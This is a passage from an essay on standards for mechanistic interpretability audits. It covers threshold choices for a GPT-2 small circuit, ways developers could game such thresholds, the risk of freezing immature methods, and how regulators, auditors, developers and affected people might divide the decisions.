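| Cost judgement | Accepting a poor circuit would waste a few days of the engineers' time. Rejecting a useful one would leave them to search all 144 heads, which they consider about as bad. They therefore tolerate a 20% error in the average. |
| Who decided | The engineers, before they saw the result. |

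The judgement about the two losses supports the 80% threshold, but no formula derives the threshold from them, and another team might reasonably choose 70% or 90%. Stating the judgement lets critics see which decision they disagree with. For example, someone who wanted to prevent the behaviour could accept every measurement in the table and still reject the circuit, because a possible gap of 3.09 is far too large for that purpose.

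The last row matters because an auditor who already knew the score was 87% could set the threshold at 80% to make the circuit pass. In a real audit, the statement should be dated, and someone other than the developer should keep a copy.

A second search method would strengthen the claim. Mechanistic Validity rates findings on a scale from "proposed" to "validated", and counts a finding as "triangulated" only after at least two procedures with different assumptions have addressed whether the circuit is unique. The guide notes that an automatic search by Conmy and colleagues found a circuit that overlapped substantially with Wang and colleagues' circuit. This supports the heads the two circuits share more than it supports the rest.

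### Gaming the standard, or freezing it

Developers who know the threshold can aim for it without improving the explanation. If the specimen had required only "at least 80%", a developer whose circuit fell short could have raised its score by deleting from it the heads that work against the right answer. The upper limit of 120% would not prevent this, because the circuit in GPT-2 small scores 114% without its negative name movers. The standard needs a second test, such as removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model.

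An auditor can make an audit harder to game by publishing the rules but withholding some of the test sentences. Lan and colleagues point to a benchmark that keeps some of its test data private. The auditor would have to release the withheld sentences later or let another auditor check them, so that others could tell whether the test was fair.

Developers can also satisfy a disclosure rule with standard phrases. "We assume that the circuit is complete" discloses an assumption but doesn't help the reader judge it. A good remedy is to ask developers what result would count against the assumption, since a vague answer is easier to spot.

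The worry that regulation could lock in immature methods is just as serious. If a regulator in 2024 had required every audit to use sparse autoencoders, companies would have had to keep using them after Google DeepMind's researchers gave them lower priority in 2025. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as activation patching and circuit discovery are likely to last, as good programming practice has outlasted particular software tools. They may be right, but the field is too young for anyone to be sure.

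A safer standard would specify what the evidence has to show and let auditors choose the method. For a claim that a model lacks some mechanism, it could require auditors to measure how often their method detects mechanisms planted in a model on purpose. Lan and colleagues also want guidelines that people can revise at any time, but companies can't prepare for rules that keep changing, and regulators can't compare audits done under different rules. Numbered versions with fixed review dates would be a reasonable compromise. Each audit report should also include an expiry date for its findings.

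### Who should set the standard?

A company could publish every assumption, threshold and judgement about how bad each error is, and still have chosen all of them to suit itself. Openness lets other people object but gives them no power to change the decision. Lan and colleagues distrust standards that authorities set for undisclosed reasons, and prefer open debate among researchers. They don't settle who would govern the guidelines or how anyone would enforce them. Interpretability researchers would also be poorly placed to decide how bad it is to refuse someone parole unfairly, since expertise in neural networks doesn't help with that question.

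Developers should be heard because they know how they built the model, which tests are practical and what effects a delay would have, but they shouldn't decide how much harm to other people counts.

*Independent auditors* know how often their methods fail and whether a proposed threshold is achievable. But their independence is fragile. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that developers give outside auditors access to proprietary models voluntarily, so an auditor who insists on a strict standard may not get it again.

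*Regulators* can apply one standard to competing companies, and in a democracy they answer to the public for it. But they depend on other people's expertise. According to the same interviews, policymakers have limited time and technical understanding and often read evaluation reports only at a high level.

*Affected people* bear the consequences and often know which question matters. They include the prisoner who suspects that his postcode raised his score and people who apply for credit. Lan and colleagues report that in 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected generic explanations for refusing credit. If a lender relied on someone's spending, it had to identify the behaviour that counted against them. An applicant can use such a specific explanation to correct a mistake or change her behaviour.

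A prisoner and someone who fears becoming his victim may weigh the two possible errors very differently, so giving affected people a say can't mean giving one group a veto. Affected people would also need help choosing between kinds of ablation.

Dividing the decisions between a regulator and auditors is probably best. The regulator would choose the behaviour, the contrast and the losses that count, after consulting affected people, developers and auditors. Auditors would choose the methods and estimate the chance of error. Developers could publicly object to any of these decisions, but would not set the losses.

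The division can't be exact, because Miller and colleagues showed that a technical choice, such as the kind of ablation, can change the question being answered. Auditors should therefore explain in plain language which question their ablation answers, and report the result under at least one reasonable alternative. If groups still disagree about the losses, the report can give the verdict under each group's threshold, so that the regulator has to defend its choice openly.

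Consultation takes time and money, and many audits don't need it. In the specimen, the engineers would suffer nearly all the harm from a mistake, so they can reasonably set the threshold themselves. The engineers could not reasonably set it alone if a company wanted to use the same circuit to certify a product for the public.
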